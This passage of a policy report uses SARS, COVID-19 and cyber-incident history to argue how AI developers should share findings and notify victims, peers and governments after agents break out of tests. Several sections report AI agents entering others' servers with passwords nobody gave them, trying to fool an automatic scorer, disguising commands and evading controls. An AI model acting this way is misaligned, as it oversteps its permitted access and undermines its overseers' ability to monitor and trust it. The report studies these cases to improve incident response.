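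During an incident, an auditor who knows the developer's systems could tell responders where the logs are and which controls have failed before. The same auditor should not lead the later review, because the reviewers might have to examine why the auditor missed the problem. The auditor's contract should guarantee access for a fixed period, so that the developer can't end that access when an incident becomes embarrassing.

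There may not be enough qualified people for both audits and emergencies. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. If six companies fill their audit teams from the same small field, the specialist a developer needs in an emergency may be under contract to a rival. Audit contracts should therefore let specialists leave for a set number of days to help with a serious incident at another company, under a confidentiality agreement both companies have already accepted.

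## Share early findings across laboratories and borders: what pandemics show

Specialists can also help from their own laboratories if the laboratories share their findings with one another each day. In March 2003 eleven laboratories began doing this for SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), a new and often fatal pneumonia, and within about a month they proved which virus caused it. Outbreaks are a good test of early sharing because the first findings are uncertain and many turn out to be wrong.

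### SARS and the report nobody could open

The earliest case of SARS probably occurred in mid-November 2002 in Foshan, in China's Guangdong province. In a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), the political scientist Yanzhong Huang describes how the Chinese bureaucracy handled an early investigation. Experts sent by the province and the national health ministry finished their report on 27 January 2003 and marked it "top secret". For three days, no provincial official authorized to open it was available. The province then sent a bulletin to its hospitals, but most of the staff were away for the Chinese New Year.

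The marking also prevented Guangdong's health officials from discussing the disease with other provinces or with neighbouring Hong Kong. Under Chinese secrecy rules, any infectious disease outbreak was a state secret until the ministry announced it. Rumours of a "deadly flu" spread by text message on 8 February, and three days later Guangdong announced 305 cases. On 23 February the province stopped press coverage again. When a Beijing hospital admitted northern China's first patient on 2 March, its doctors had little information about what they were treating.

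Sharing the report alone would not have stopped the outbreak. It didn't mention signs that the disease was highly contagious or call for strict precautions. By the end of February, nearly half of the 900 patients in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, were health workers. But doctors elsewhere could have compared the report with what they saw on their own wards and corrected it.

On 3 April 2003, China's health minister said Beijing had recorded 12 SARS cases and three deaths. Jiang Yanyong, a 71-year-old surgeon at a military hospital, knew this was false because colleagues at another military hospital had told him of 60 patients and seven deaths there alone. TIME's *Beijing's SARS Attack* (2003) published his signed statement on 8 April. He said officials had briefed the military hospitals about SARS in early March but told staff to keep quiet to avoid disturbing the annual meeting of the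 national legislature.

Experts from the World Health Organization (WHO) then visited the hospitals. On 16 April one of them guessed that Beijing had 100 to 200 cases, against an official count of 37, according to VOA's *China Not Reporting All SARS Cases, Charges WHO* (2003). Four days later the government announced 339 previously undisclosed cases. The next day, WHO's *Update on China* (2003) reported another 109 cases and said that the health minister and Beijing's mayor had been removed from their Communist Party posts.

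The government denied a cover-up. The Los Angeles Times' *China Admits SARS Outbreak Far Worse, Fires 2 Key Officials* quoted its explanation that hospitals under different authorities had not shared their statistics. This was partly true, since the military hospitals withheld their figures from the health ministry until mid-April. But in trying to keep the public calm, the city had also hidden the scale of the outbreak from the national leaders in charge of the response, and on 2 April the premier chaired a meeting that declared SARS under control.

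Jiang remained under state surveillance until he died at 91, as Feng (2023) reported in *Doctor who exposed the size of the 2003 SARS outbreak dies*.

### Eleven laboratories and a daily call

WHO telephoned the laboratories over the weekend of 15 and 16 March 2003, and all of them agreed to join. It wanted laboratories that could detect many kinds of microbe, had worked with WHO before, could get samples from patients and had the means to prove that a microbe caused the disease. The laboratories exchanged samples, spoke by telephone every day and posted images, test recipes and results on a secure website.

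| Date in 2003 | What the laboratories found |
|---|---|
| 18 March | A German laboratory sees what looks like a paramyxovirus, from the family that includes measles. A Hong Kong laboratory gets uncertain signs of metapneumovirus, which scientists then placed in the same family |
| 21 March | Rotterdam finds no metapneumovirus in the German samples. The University of Hong Kong reports growing an unknown agent from two patients |
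| 22–23 March | A US laboratory sees particles like a coronavirus, confirms them with a genetic sequence and posts the material others need to test for it |
| 24–26 March | More laboratories find the coronavirus |
| 1–9 April | A Dutch laboratory infects monkeys to find out which virus causes the disease |
| 16 April | The network announces that the coronavirus causes SARS |

On 20 March, WHO's *Investigation of causative agent gains momentum* (2003) told the public that research was focused on the paramyxovirus family. Within a day, the laboratories had results suggesting a different virus family. The mistake did little harm because other laboratories had samples from the same patients and could check the claim immediately.

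An earlier mistake lasted longer. On 18 February the chief virologist of China's disease control centre (CDC) announced that the cause was chlamydia, a bacterium, after examining only two samples. By law, only that centre could hold samples of the virus. Researchers from other Chinese institutions travelled to Guangdong for samples but could not get any, so few people could check the claim. In April, a Beijing laboratory was still reporting chlamydia from post-mortem samples.

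Researchers also kept finding metapneumovirus in patients, which suggested that two viruses might be acting together. The experiment on monkeys mostly settled the question, because those infected with the coronavirus alone developed the full disease, while those given metapneumovirus alone had little more than a runny nose.

We can't know how quickly one laboratory would have identified the virus alone. Several found it within days of one another, so a single laboratory might not have taken much longer. The network probably saved more time on proof, which came 26 days after Hong Kong's message on 21 March and required patients, samples and animals that no single laboratory had.

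### How the network protected credit and confidentiality

The laboratories were academic rivals, and each could have lost credit for a major discovery by showing its results to the others. They therefore agreed to use shared data only for the joint project. Anyone who wanted to take data outside the network needed approval from the laboratory that had produced them. The network announced the cause jointly, but individual laboratories had already published papers under their own names, so they still received credit for their work.

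Another rule kept laboratory data separate from official case counts, to avoid discrepancies between the network's results and the numbers that governments reported. This made it easier for a government to let its scientists take part, and laboratories in Beijing and Guangdong joined in early April. But it also left the network badly placed to expose a false count. Jiang and the WHO inspectors did that without the network's help.

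### COVID-19: days lost before 11 January 2020

Chinese scientists quickly decoded the virus that causes COVID-19, but China delayed releasing the genome. An Associated Press investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), reported that a team at the Wuhan Institute of Virology had the full genome by 2 January. Two other government laboratories and Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory in Shanghai had it by 5 January. But China's National Health Commission had issued a confidential notice forbidding laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission.

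Officials later said the notice was meant to prevent an accidental release of the virus and to have four state laboratories identify it at the same time, so that the results would be consistent. The first reason justifies controlling samples but not withholding the genome, since publishing a genome can't release the virus. The second resembles OpenAI's reason for writing late to Services Australia. The results were worth checking, but the laboratories could have published a provisional sequence in the meantime. The South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus* adds that competition within the Chinese health system was largely to blame for the delay.

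Zhang's team published its sequence on 11 January through a colleague in Australia, before officials released theirs. The next day the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification".

An earlier attempt to share the sequence failed in the United States. On 28 December 2019 Ren Lili, a virologist in Beijing, submitted a nearly identical one to GenBank, a public database run by the US National Institutes of Health. Firstpost's *Chinese scientist revealed COVID sequence weeks ahead of official release* reports that GenBank found the submission incomplete and asked for more annotations. Ren did not resubmit it, and GenBank removed it from the queue on 16 January, by which time the other version was public. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Investigation Reveals China's Lack of COVID-19 Transparency* cites the episode as evidence that China withheld information. That is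 a fair criticism of the government, but Ren had tried to publish. GenBank treated an important sequence as a routine incomplete submission, much as Services Australia treated OpenAI's email as a bug report.

Other countries used the genome within days. On 13 January, WHO published a test protocol from a laboratory in Berlin. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health finalized a vaccine design the same day. South Korea approved its first commercial test on 4 February, and the first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March.

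The cost of waiting depends on how fast the problem grows. If infections double every *d* days, a delay of *t* days multiplies them by

2^(*t*/*d*)

If infections double every week, roughly the early pace in Wuhan, they multiply by 2.4 in the nine days from 2 to 11 January and by four in the two weeks from 28 December to 11 January. The virologist Jesse Bloom told the Sun Journal that those two weeks would have made a tangible difference to quite a few people's lives. This calculation probably overstates the harm from the delay, because a genome helps only once someone has used it to develop a test and the test is in use.

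### Seven weeks to a usable test in the United States

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed its own test in January. The Food and Drug Administration authorised it on 4 February, and the CDC began sending kits to state laboratories. Within days, many of the laboratories found that one component gave positive results on samples that contained no virus. The CDC later traced the faults in the first kits to contamination in one component and a design flaw in another.

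Other laboratories, in hospitals and universities, could have used tests they had developed themselves. The FDA normally allowed this, but once the government declared an emergency, they needed the FDA's authorisation first. This rule was meant to keep out bad tests, but it left the country dependent on one supplier, whose test didn't work.

In Seattle, a research group led by Helen Chu had thousands of swabs from a flu study. Officials objected to testing them for the coronavirus because her laboratory was not certified to diagnose patients and the volunteers had agreed only to a flu study. On 25 February the group tested some swabs anyway, and soon found an infected local teenager with no recent travel.

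State laboratories asked the FDA for more freedom on 24 February. Two days later, the FDA let them use the CDC's kit without the faulty component. On 29 February, seven weeks after the genome became public, it allowed certified laboratories to use their own tests once they had checked them, without waiting for its review to finish.

The FDA had reason to be cautious. In March it let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without authorisation. Many worked badly, and the FDA tightened the rules in early May. But a laboratory that can check a test against known samples needs less supervision than a buyer who can't.

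An AI incident could have the same bottleneck if a national agency approved only one tool for finding copies of an agent. A company that searched its network with a faulty tool and found nothing would believe it was safe. Agencies should let several competent groups search by different methods, test each method on machines where someone has planted a known copy, and tell everyone immediately when a method fails.

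### The duty to report within three days

Governments rewrote the International Health Regulations in 2005, largely because of SARS, and the new version took effect in June 2007. It requires a national authority to assess an urgent event within 48 hours of receiving a report. If the event might be an international emergency, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of that assessment.

Officials decide whether to notify by asking whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread across borders and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, they must notify. They must also notify every case of a few diseases, including SARS. They do not need to know the cause first, and the government sends further details as it learns them.

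The regulations also give some protection to a government that reports an outbreak. WHO generally may not share an early notification with other governments until a condition is met, such as a declared emergency or confirmed international spread. WHO can also follow up press reports and other unofficial sources, and a government must give at least a first reply within 24 hours when WHO asks about them. WHO may therefore learn of an outbreak even if an official hides it.

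The regulations are hard to enforce because they set no penalties. On 1 January 2020 WHO asked China about press reports of pneumonia in Wuhan. Chinese officials supplied information on 3 January, and WHO's staff spent the following weeks pressing for more detail while praising China in public. Health Policy Watch's *WHO Officials Faced ‘Considerable Frustration’ With China’s Delays* describes how their private recordings differed from their public statements. WHO depended on China's cooperation, much as METR depends on the goodwill of developers.

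A three-day limit would still have required a notice in the Medicare case by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI sent one.

### When reporting costs the reporter

In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending WHO samples of H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more people there than in any other country. An Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian sample, and the government objected that Indonesians probably could not afford it or get it in time. Withholding samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians, because laboratories needed the samples to see whether the virus was becoming more contagious. But the complaint was reasonable, and an appeal to scientific openness would not have addressed it.

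WHO's members took until May 2011 to agree on an answer, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Countries share samples of flu viruses with pandemic potential through WHO's laboratories. A vaccine maker that receives samples signs a contract with WHO and chooses among commitments such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine or reserving the same share at an affordable price. Companies that use the laboratory system also pay half of its running costs. Laboratories must acknowledge the scientists who supplied a sample and try to involve them in the research. The framework covers only pandemic flu, so it did not apply to COVID-19.

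On 25 November 2021, South African scientists announced a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, which WHO named Omicron the next day. Within a day of the announcement, Britain stopped flights from six southern African countries, and the United States and the European Union soon imposed their own restrictions. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. Dutch officials later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's announcement.

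The bans may have slowed the variant's spread a little, but it had already reached other countries. They also threatened the research, because South African laboratories received their sequencing chemicals by air. The regulations require governments to send WHO the scientific reasons for such bans, but don't give it the power to lift them. Britain kept its list until 15 December and the United States kept its ban until 31 December. It would be hard to prove that the bans made any country slower to report later, but a health minister deciding whether to announce a variant would surely remember them.

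A developer that reports first could face the same penalty. The flawed tests at Irregular let models from four developers into outside systems. If a government had suspended only the first developer to admit it, the other three could have kept running their models. Any restriction that follows a report should cover everyone with the same exposure, and officials should lift it once the evidence no longer supports it. A victim of an AI incident could also have the same complaint as Indonesia, because the server logs it hands over help the developer and its rivals improve their products. In return, the victim should receive the findings and early access to any fix.

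### An agreement that still lacks its annex

The WHO Pandemic Agreement is meant to settle these questions for more diseases. According to WHO, its members adopted the agreement as a legally binding instrument on 20 May 2025, but countries can't sign or ratify it until they finish its annex on *pathogen access and benefit-sharing*. The annex would govern how countries share dangerous microbes, their genetic sequences, and the vaccines, tests and drugs that result.

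Negotiators missed the first deadline, the World Health Assembly of May 2026, and Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’* reported that all members supported more time. When talks resumed on 14 September, nearly every regional group spoke about contracts with drug companies. Developing countries demanded that these contracts be binding, according to Cullinan (2026) in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*. The September meeting did not settle what a country must do when it detects a pathogen, or which laboratories and sequence databases would take part, according to Ramakrishnan (2026) in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*. After another round ended on 13 November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave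 the assembly of May 2027 as the new target.

Countries took four years after Indonesia's protest to agree on a framework, and the broader agreement may still be unfinished more than seven years after the first COVID-19 cases. If developers and governments wait for a serious AI incident before negotiating terms for sharing findings, they will probably have to handle that incident, and perhaps several more, without agreed terms.

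### Chatham House's comparison of three crises

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, examines which past crises led to better international rules. It compares the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and COVID-19.

| Crisis | Type of response | What helped or hindered |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis | Central banks and finance ministries intervened with emergency powers | All major economies suffered at once, experts understood how the damage spread, and the institutions already existed |
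| WannaCry | Companies and cyber authorities shared information through informal contacts | The problem was narrow and technical, and Britain's new cyber security centre had credibility, but no international body had jurisdiction |
| COVID-19 | Governments improvised separately | They disputed the origin, distrusted experts, competed for vaccines and had given WHO few powers |

Chatham House concludes that crises mostly speed up the use of existing channels. The SARS network supports this, since WHO modelled it partly on its flu laboratories and could recruit the members in a weekend. The financial crisis also showed the danger of giving poorer countries little influence over rules that affect them.

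The WannaCry attack bears most directly on outside expertise. It locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Some hospitals shut down their systems because central advice had not reached them in time. By that evening an independent researcher had stopped the spread by registering a web domain that the program checked for. He had no official role in the response, but he had a copy of the program and was free to examine it. Microsoft had released a fix for the underlying flaw two months earlier, so many victims suffered more from slow maintenance than from secrecy.

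The paper measures success mainly by the reforms that followed, not by whether the response limited the damage. A well-handled incident might lead to few reforms because nobody was alarmed. Comparing three hand-picked crises also can't show which of their many differences mattered. The comparison is therefore better evidence for preparing channels in advance than for any particular rule about what to share.

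For AI, Chatham House recommends agreements drafted before a crisis, emergency channels between companies and governments, and rapid-response teams drawn from allied countries' AI safety institutes. It suggests anonymous or combined reports as a short-term substitute where competition prevents developers from sharing. These could reveal a common fault, such as the one at Irregular. But only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a detailed report would often identify the company.

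### What carries over to AI

A virus spreads whether or not anyone publishes its genome. Publication lets defenders develop a test within days, and very few people could use the genome to make the virus. But anyone may be able to use a working attack found by an AI agent within minutes of its publication. Attack details are therefore better shared within a closed network, as SARS findings were, than released publicly, as the coronavirus genome was on 11 January 2020. Public release is better suited to a description that lets others look for the behaviour but not repeat it.

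The growth formula also applies to only some AI incidents. If an agent is copying itself to new machines and the copies double every six hours, there will be sixteen times as many after one day of silence. If the developer has switched the agent off and has good evidence that no copies exist, nothing is growing, and taking a few days to check may do little harm. But the victim may still have an open flaw, as Services Australia did, that someone else could find, so the victim should be told about the incident immediately in either case.

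Concealment is harder to get around in an AI incident than in a pandemic. In 2003 patients in several countries had SARS, so laboratories in Hong Kong, Germany and the United States could study the virus without China's permission. After an AI incident, usually only the developer has the model and the full transcripts. A victim's logs or a cloud provider's records can show what an agent did on their machines but rarely why, so outside laboratories can't repeat the developer's work unless the developer gives them access.

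Commercial rivalry is also harder to manage than academic rivalry. A laboratory that shared its SARS data mainly needed to know it would get credit for a discovery. A developer that shares a transcript may give away a training method, lose customers and supply evidence to people who want to sue it. Developers will therefore want enforceable limits on how recipients use the material, as well as rules on credit. The table adapts the network's practices to an AI incident to account for those differences.

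| Practice in 2003 | Version for an AI incident |
|---|---|
| WHO recruited laboratories with known skills and a history of working together | Agree on the research groups, AI safety institutes and rival developers' safety staff beforehand, and start with the few who are needed |
| Laboratories exchanged patient samples | Exchange selected transcripts and logs, and let outsiders run tests on the developer's machines |
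| They posted negative results as well as discoveries | Do the same, and state how sure the finder is and what result would disprove the finding |
| They spoke daily and used a secure website | Speak daily, but use phones and machines that the agent can't reach |
| The laboratory that produced data approved any outside use | Keep this rule, except for warnings to people in immediate danger |
| Laboratory data stayed separate from official case counts | Keep the technical discussion separate from questions of blame, but let someone else check the developer's count of affected machines |

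In the invented case, the developer could ask such a group on the first night whether other models have used passwords that nobody gave them, and under what conditions. It could do this without sending anyone the attack. If two laboratories had seen the same thing, the engineers would know by morning that the cause probably lay in something the models or their tests had in common. If nobody had seen it, the engineers could go back to looking at whatever was peculiar to their own agent.

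## Notify the people affected, other developers and governments

In the invented case, the developer would have several notices to send on the first night, and it should not hold one back until the others are ready. The company whose server the agent entered needs to be told before the morning call, because the stolen password may still work and the company may not know it was stolen. Laboratories that compare findings can wait for the call.

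| Whom to tell | When | What to include at once | What can follow | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim | Within an hour of identifying its system | System and account affected, times, what to do now, a phone contact | The agent's commands, then the cause | Phone call, then a written notice |
| Cloud provider and software maker | The same night | Accounts or product involved, and the flaw if known | Test results that help with a lasting repair | Their security desks, by phone if a copy may be running |
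| National cyber agency, at home and in the victim's country | The same night | What the agent did, whether it is contained, who else knows | Number of machines, cause, repairs | Duty desk, by phone |
| Other developers | The next morning, or sooner if they may share the cause | The behaviour and the conditions that produced it | Tests that others can run | An agreed industry channel, or one safety lead to another |
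| Regulators | By the shortest deadline that might apply | Date and a plain description | A full report | The official form or address |
| People whose records the agent opened | Once someone knows whose they are | What was exposed and how to protect themselves | Corrections | Usually through the organisation that held the records |

The liaison officer should be responsible for the list of people and organizations to notify. Lawyers, the press office and the safety team should agree on message templates before an incident, because if they must all approve each message from scratch, the last message won't go out until the next day.

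### The victim

Services Australia treated OpenAI's email as a bug report, so a first notice should begin with the fact that the sender's AI agent entered the recipient's system.

A stranger who calls late at night and tells a company to change its passwords sounds like a fraudster. The caller should invite the company to call back through the main number on the developer's website, and should never ask for a password or send a link. The developer's switchboard staff need to know where to transfer the call. If nobody at the affected company answers, the national cyber agency may have a contact. Companies can also publish a security contact on their websites, for example in a *security.txt* file, which is a standard place to list one.

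In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to coordinate with affected parties (practice 8), followed by practices on notifying government (9) and informing the public (10). The agencies also ask for channels for outsiders to report incidents to developers. Such a channel could have helped Hugging Face in July, when its investigators found the name of an OpenAI server.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test agents. Because the practices are voluntary, a victim can't use them to demand a prompt warning or a copy of the agent's commands. The victim probably has no contract with the developer either. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, add that the main US hacking law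 requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself. A short law giving victims a right to early notice and to the records of what happened on their own machines would close most of this gap.

### A sample first notice

The developer in the invented case could phone the other company and then send this.

> TLP:AMBER+STRICT. You may also pass this notice to your security contractor. At 18:42 UTC today, an AI agent that we were testing logged in to your server build-04. Neither you nor we had authorised this. This is a first notice, and some of it may prove wrong. We know that the agent used a valid password for the account "backup" and stayed connected for 38 minutes. We stopped that copy of the agent at 19:31. We do not know whether it read, copied or changed any files, how it got the password, or whether another copy is running. We are searching our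 systems for other copies and saving the agent's records. By 23:00 we will give you a list of the commands it ran on your server. Please change that account's password now, save the server's logs, and copy its memory before you restart it. Please discuss this by phone, because we cannot rule out that the agent can read messages on your network. To check that this notice is genuine, call the main number on our website and ask for the incident lead. We will call you at 23:00 even if we have learned nothing new.

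The notice names the account because the victim has to change its password. It leaves out the reusable technique used to find the password. It also omits speculation about the agent's motive, since a wrong guess could send the victim's staff looking in the wrong place.

A cautious lawyer may want to change "an AI agent that we were testing" to "an automated process", but this would remove the most useful fact in the message. If the victim's staff think they are dealing with an ordinary criminal, they may waste time looking for a ransom demand, and may not expect that copies of the agent can act while they are talking.

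### Other developers

Another developer's agents may be about to do the same thing, especially if both companies use the same testing firm or software. The Frontier Model Forum runs the main private channel for such warnings. Six members have tried it out: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Their agreement covers three kinds of information: flaws in models, such as *jailbreaks* (inputs that get around a model's safeguards); threats to models, such as a group trying to steal them; and dangerous capabilities, including hacking and acting without supervision. The invented case would fit best in the third kind. A member that received the warning could use it to improve its monitoring, tests, safeguards or incident plans, but not to build a better product.

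The Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements but gives no examples, so outsiders can't tell how frank the members are. Four of the six members had models that broke out through the same fault at Irregular, yet they announced it separately. The channel also leaves out Nvidia and xAI, which signed the White House accord, and all Chinese developers. A warning that matters to these companies would have to be sent to them directly, passed through a government or made public.

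Competition law limits what rivals may tell one another, because companies that exchange prices, costs or release plans may use them to compete less. It is much less of an obstacle to technical warnings. In a 2014 policy statement, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement among developers to pause the same product is riskier, because it restricts what customers can buy. After a warning, each company should decide for itself whether to pause, or a government should request a pause.

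Developers also need to separate trade secrets from what they share. Recipients usually need to know what the agent did and under what conditions, which the developer can describe without mentioning its training method, computing budget or next release. In the invented case, the message might be: "In a long bug-finding test, an agent with network access used a password nobody gave it. Check similar tests for logins you did not authorise." This would take a few minutes to write, and the recipients could start searching before anyone had explained the behaviour.

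### What the law requires

No US federal law generally requires developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models, as Merken and Scarcella (2026) explained in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* Older laws cover some consequences of that behaviour. For example, all 50 states require companies to tell people about certain leaks of personal data. The table lists the main rules and practices aimed at AI, and the securities rule for public companies.

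| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", described below | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour notice a suitable public safety authority | Exempt from public-records requests, but the state may pass reports to the federal government |
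| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | State authorities | Varies, so ask before filing trade secrets |
| EU AI Act | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets, but may share under confidentiality agreements with other countries |
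| EU code of practice, for developers that sign it | The same, with serious cybersecurity breaches listed explicitly | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The AI Office | As under the Act |
| US practices of October 2026 | A control incident, with severity affecting which practices apply | None that binds | Government | None that a voluntary document can guarantee |
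| US securities rules | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it does | The public, in a filing | None, though the attorney general can allow a delay for national security or public safety |

Most of the notification deadlines start running when the company discovers an incident or reaches a decision about it, so a developer that doesn't search its test logs can go for months without missing one.

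Companies could also misunderstand what triggers the US practices. A press release from the NSA (2026) describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts", but the guidance itself includes events that affect nobody outside the developer. A company that followed the press release would leave out some of the early warnings that the practices are meant to catch, such as agents sending one another messages through a package store.

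### Why the Hugging Face breach may have fallen below the state threshold

According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), the three state laws define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach caused no such harm.

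The fourth category requires no injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought the breach arguably met the testing condition, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and had not planned an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, since the agents might simply have used every available means to finish the task. Increased catastrophic risk seemed the hardest condition to meet. Most improvements in a model increase what could go wrong, and this breach fell far short of mass injury.

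They wrote in July, before METR reported that the agents wanted to fool the automatic scorer and that some had disguised their commands. Those findings make it easier to argue that the agents were deceptive, but they are much weaker evidence of a catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta concluded at the end of November that no breakout so far had clearly met the definition.

Whatever the right answer is for July, this trigger is impractical because a company can't know whether it must report until it has established whether its model was being deceptive and what that implies about the risk of catastrophe. Even METR's team, which had the transcripts, could not settle every question about the agents' behaviour. Arnold and Llerena point out that a report is supposed to produce that information, so a law shouldn't require it beforehand. Even when the duty applies, the laws require little more than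 a date and a brief summary.

### The EU inquiry

OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the breach, according to Fischer and Presta, although the company's technical report does not mention notifying any government. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach. It caused no death or injury, did not disrupt critical infrastructure and arguably did no serious harm to property. The European Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding. If the code's five-day limit applied, it ran from the day OpenAI learned its model was involved. The first report would then have been due by 25 July, before OpenAI had finished shutting the models down.

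Other developers could conclude that a company that reports voluntarily invites an investigation, while one that stays silent may be left alone. The AI Office could make this harmful conclusion less likely by saying publicly what an adequate first report contains. The Office does have a fair reason to want more than a thin notice, since companies would send only that if it ended the matter. It should accept a brief report on the first day, require a fuller one by a fixed date, and investigate if the fuller report doesn't arrive.

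The fuller report should answer questions that a first notice can't. Arnold and Llerena list several, some of them from the researcher Stephen Casper: how hard it was to escape the test environment, what instructions and incentives the model had, whether the developer had seen similar behaviour before, how long detection took, and how much effort it took to regain control. Asking about earlier behaviour could have revealed that OpenAI had seen the message board in May.

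### The White House channel

The task force that President Trump announced in October adopted its charter in the middle of that month (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". If the 120 days began when the charter was adopted, they end in mid-February 2027.

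By November, the task force was also discussing how to get critical sectors to report cyberattacks that use AI, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). The reports would come from victims, who sometimes notice an attack first. A separate federal rule for critical infrastructure would require reports of substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and of ransom payments within 24. The rule was expected to be finalized in September, according to *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (SC Media, 2026), but it was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

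CISA's incident form now has fields for techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods attackers use. These fields suit a cautious first notice quite well. A developer can name the general method, so that an analyst knows what to look for, without revealing the working attack.

A developer should call the national cyber agency now rather than wait for the White House to finish its reporting channel. Before relying on the task force, the developer should ask it who answers at night, which agencies will see a report, and whether any of them can use the report in a case against the sender. The last question matters because the FTC's chairman co-leads the task force with the director of national intelligence, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The FTC can pursue companies for concealing known security weaknesses, so a developer's lawyers will hesitate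 to send the FTC's chairman a frank account of one.

### Triggers that a duty engineer can apply

Five events from 2026 provide a small test of possible triggers: the attacks on Hugging Face, on Medicare and on Gemini's three victims, the police tip, and the visa applications. None of them clearly met the states' definition. A simpler trigger, that an agent did something significant on someone else's system without instructions, would have covered all five. An engineer can usually check this from the logs without deciding whether the model was deceptive.

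Five known cases can't show how many false alarms the simple trigger would cause, and it is easy to devise a rule that fits past cases. The trigger would also miss an incident that stays inside the developer, such as an agent copying its own weights to a hidden machine, so a usable list needs a few more entries.

| What the engineer sees | Whom to tell, and how soon |
|---|---|
| The agent acted on a system that belongs to someone else | The victim within an hour, the national cyber agency the same night |
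| A copy may be running outside the developer's control | The cloud provider and the agency immediately |
| Someone's life may be in danger | Emergency services and the victim immediately |
| The agent disabled or evaded a control but stayed inside | The agency within 24 hours |
| The cause may lie in a shared tool or supplier | The supplier and its other customers within 24 hours |
| A near-miss with none of these features | A monthly summary |

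If the victim or a copy of the AI is in another country, that country's cyber agency should be notified at the same time as the one in the developer's country. Governments could agree on common criteria for when to do this, perhaps modelled on the short list of questions used to decide when a health ministry must notify WHO.

A law could apply the same 24-hour limit to any of these first notices, as California already does for danger to life. That limit would have sped up OpenAI's notice to Australia, though not its discovery of the breach. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill in Congress that would require companies to report certain behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm.

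Arnold and Llerena would base the trigger on events likely to change the government's understanding of the risk, such as an unexpected behaviour or a failed safeguard, and let an agency adjust the details as people learn which events matter. This is a better basis for a law than a fixed list, which will become outdated, but applying it takes more judgement than an engineer can exercise during an incident in the middle of the night. The agency could use their principle to write and revise a list like the one above.

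They also think that events like the Hugging Face breach may allow later deadlines, so that staff can concentrate on containment. That is reasonable for the full report to a regulator, but delaying the notice to a victim would be harmful, because the victim may be the only one able to block the route the agent used to get in.

In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) calls for a framework that ties reporting rules to their public purposes, which would also help with AI incidents. A report that lets someone stop the harm is needed within hours, but one that helps officials learn about a new kind of behaviour can take weeks, and the extra time will make it better.

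### What early notice can cost

Early notices will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a false alarm costs the victim *C* hours of work, a real intrusion that continues unannounced costs it *H* hours, and the chance that the intrusion is real is *p*. A warning is worth sending when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If a false alarm wastes 10 hours and an unannounced intrusion wastes 500, the developer should warn the victim whenever the chance of an intrusion exceeds about 2%. A shutdown at a hospital does far more harm than 10 wasted hours, so the developer needs much stronger evidence to ask for one than to ask for a new password. The developer can keep *C* low by requesting only precautions that cause little disruption at first. The formula leaves out the loss of trust after repeated false alarms, which is a reason to correct a mistaken notice quickly and explain what went wrong.

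The Frontier Model Forum warns that tight deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume the root cause is already known. This is a good argument for keeping the first notice short, but it doesn't justify delay, because the notice can state that the cause is unknown.

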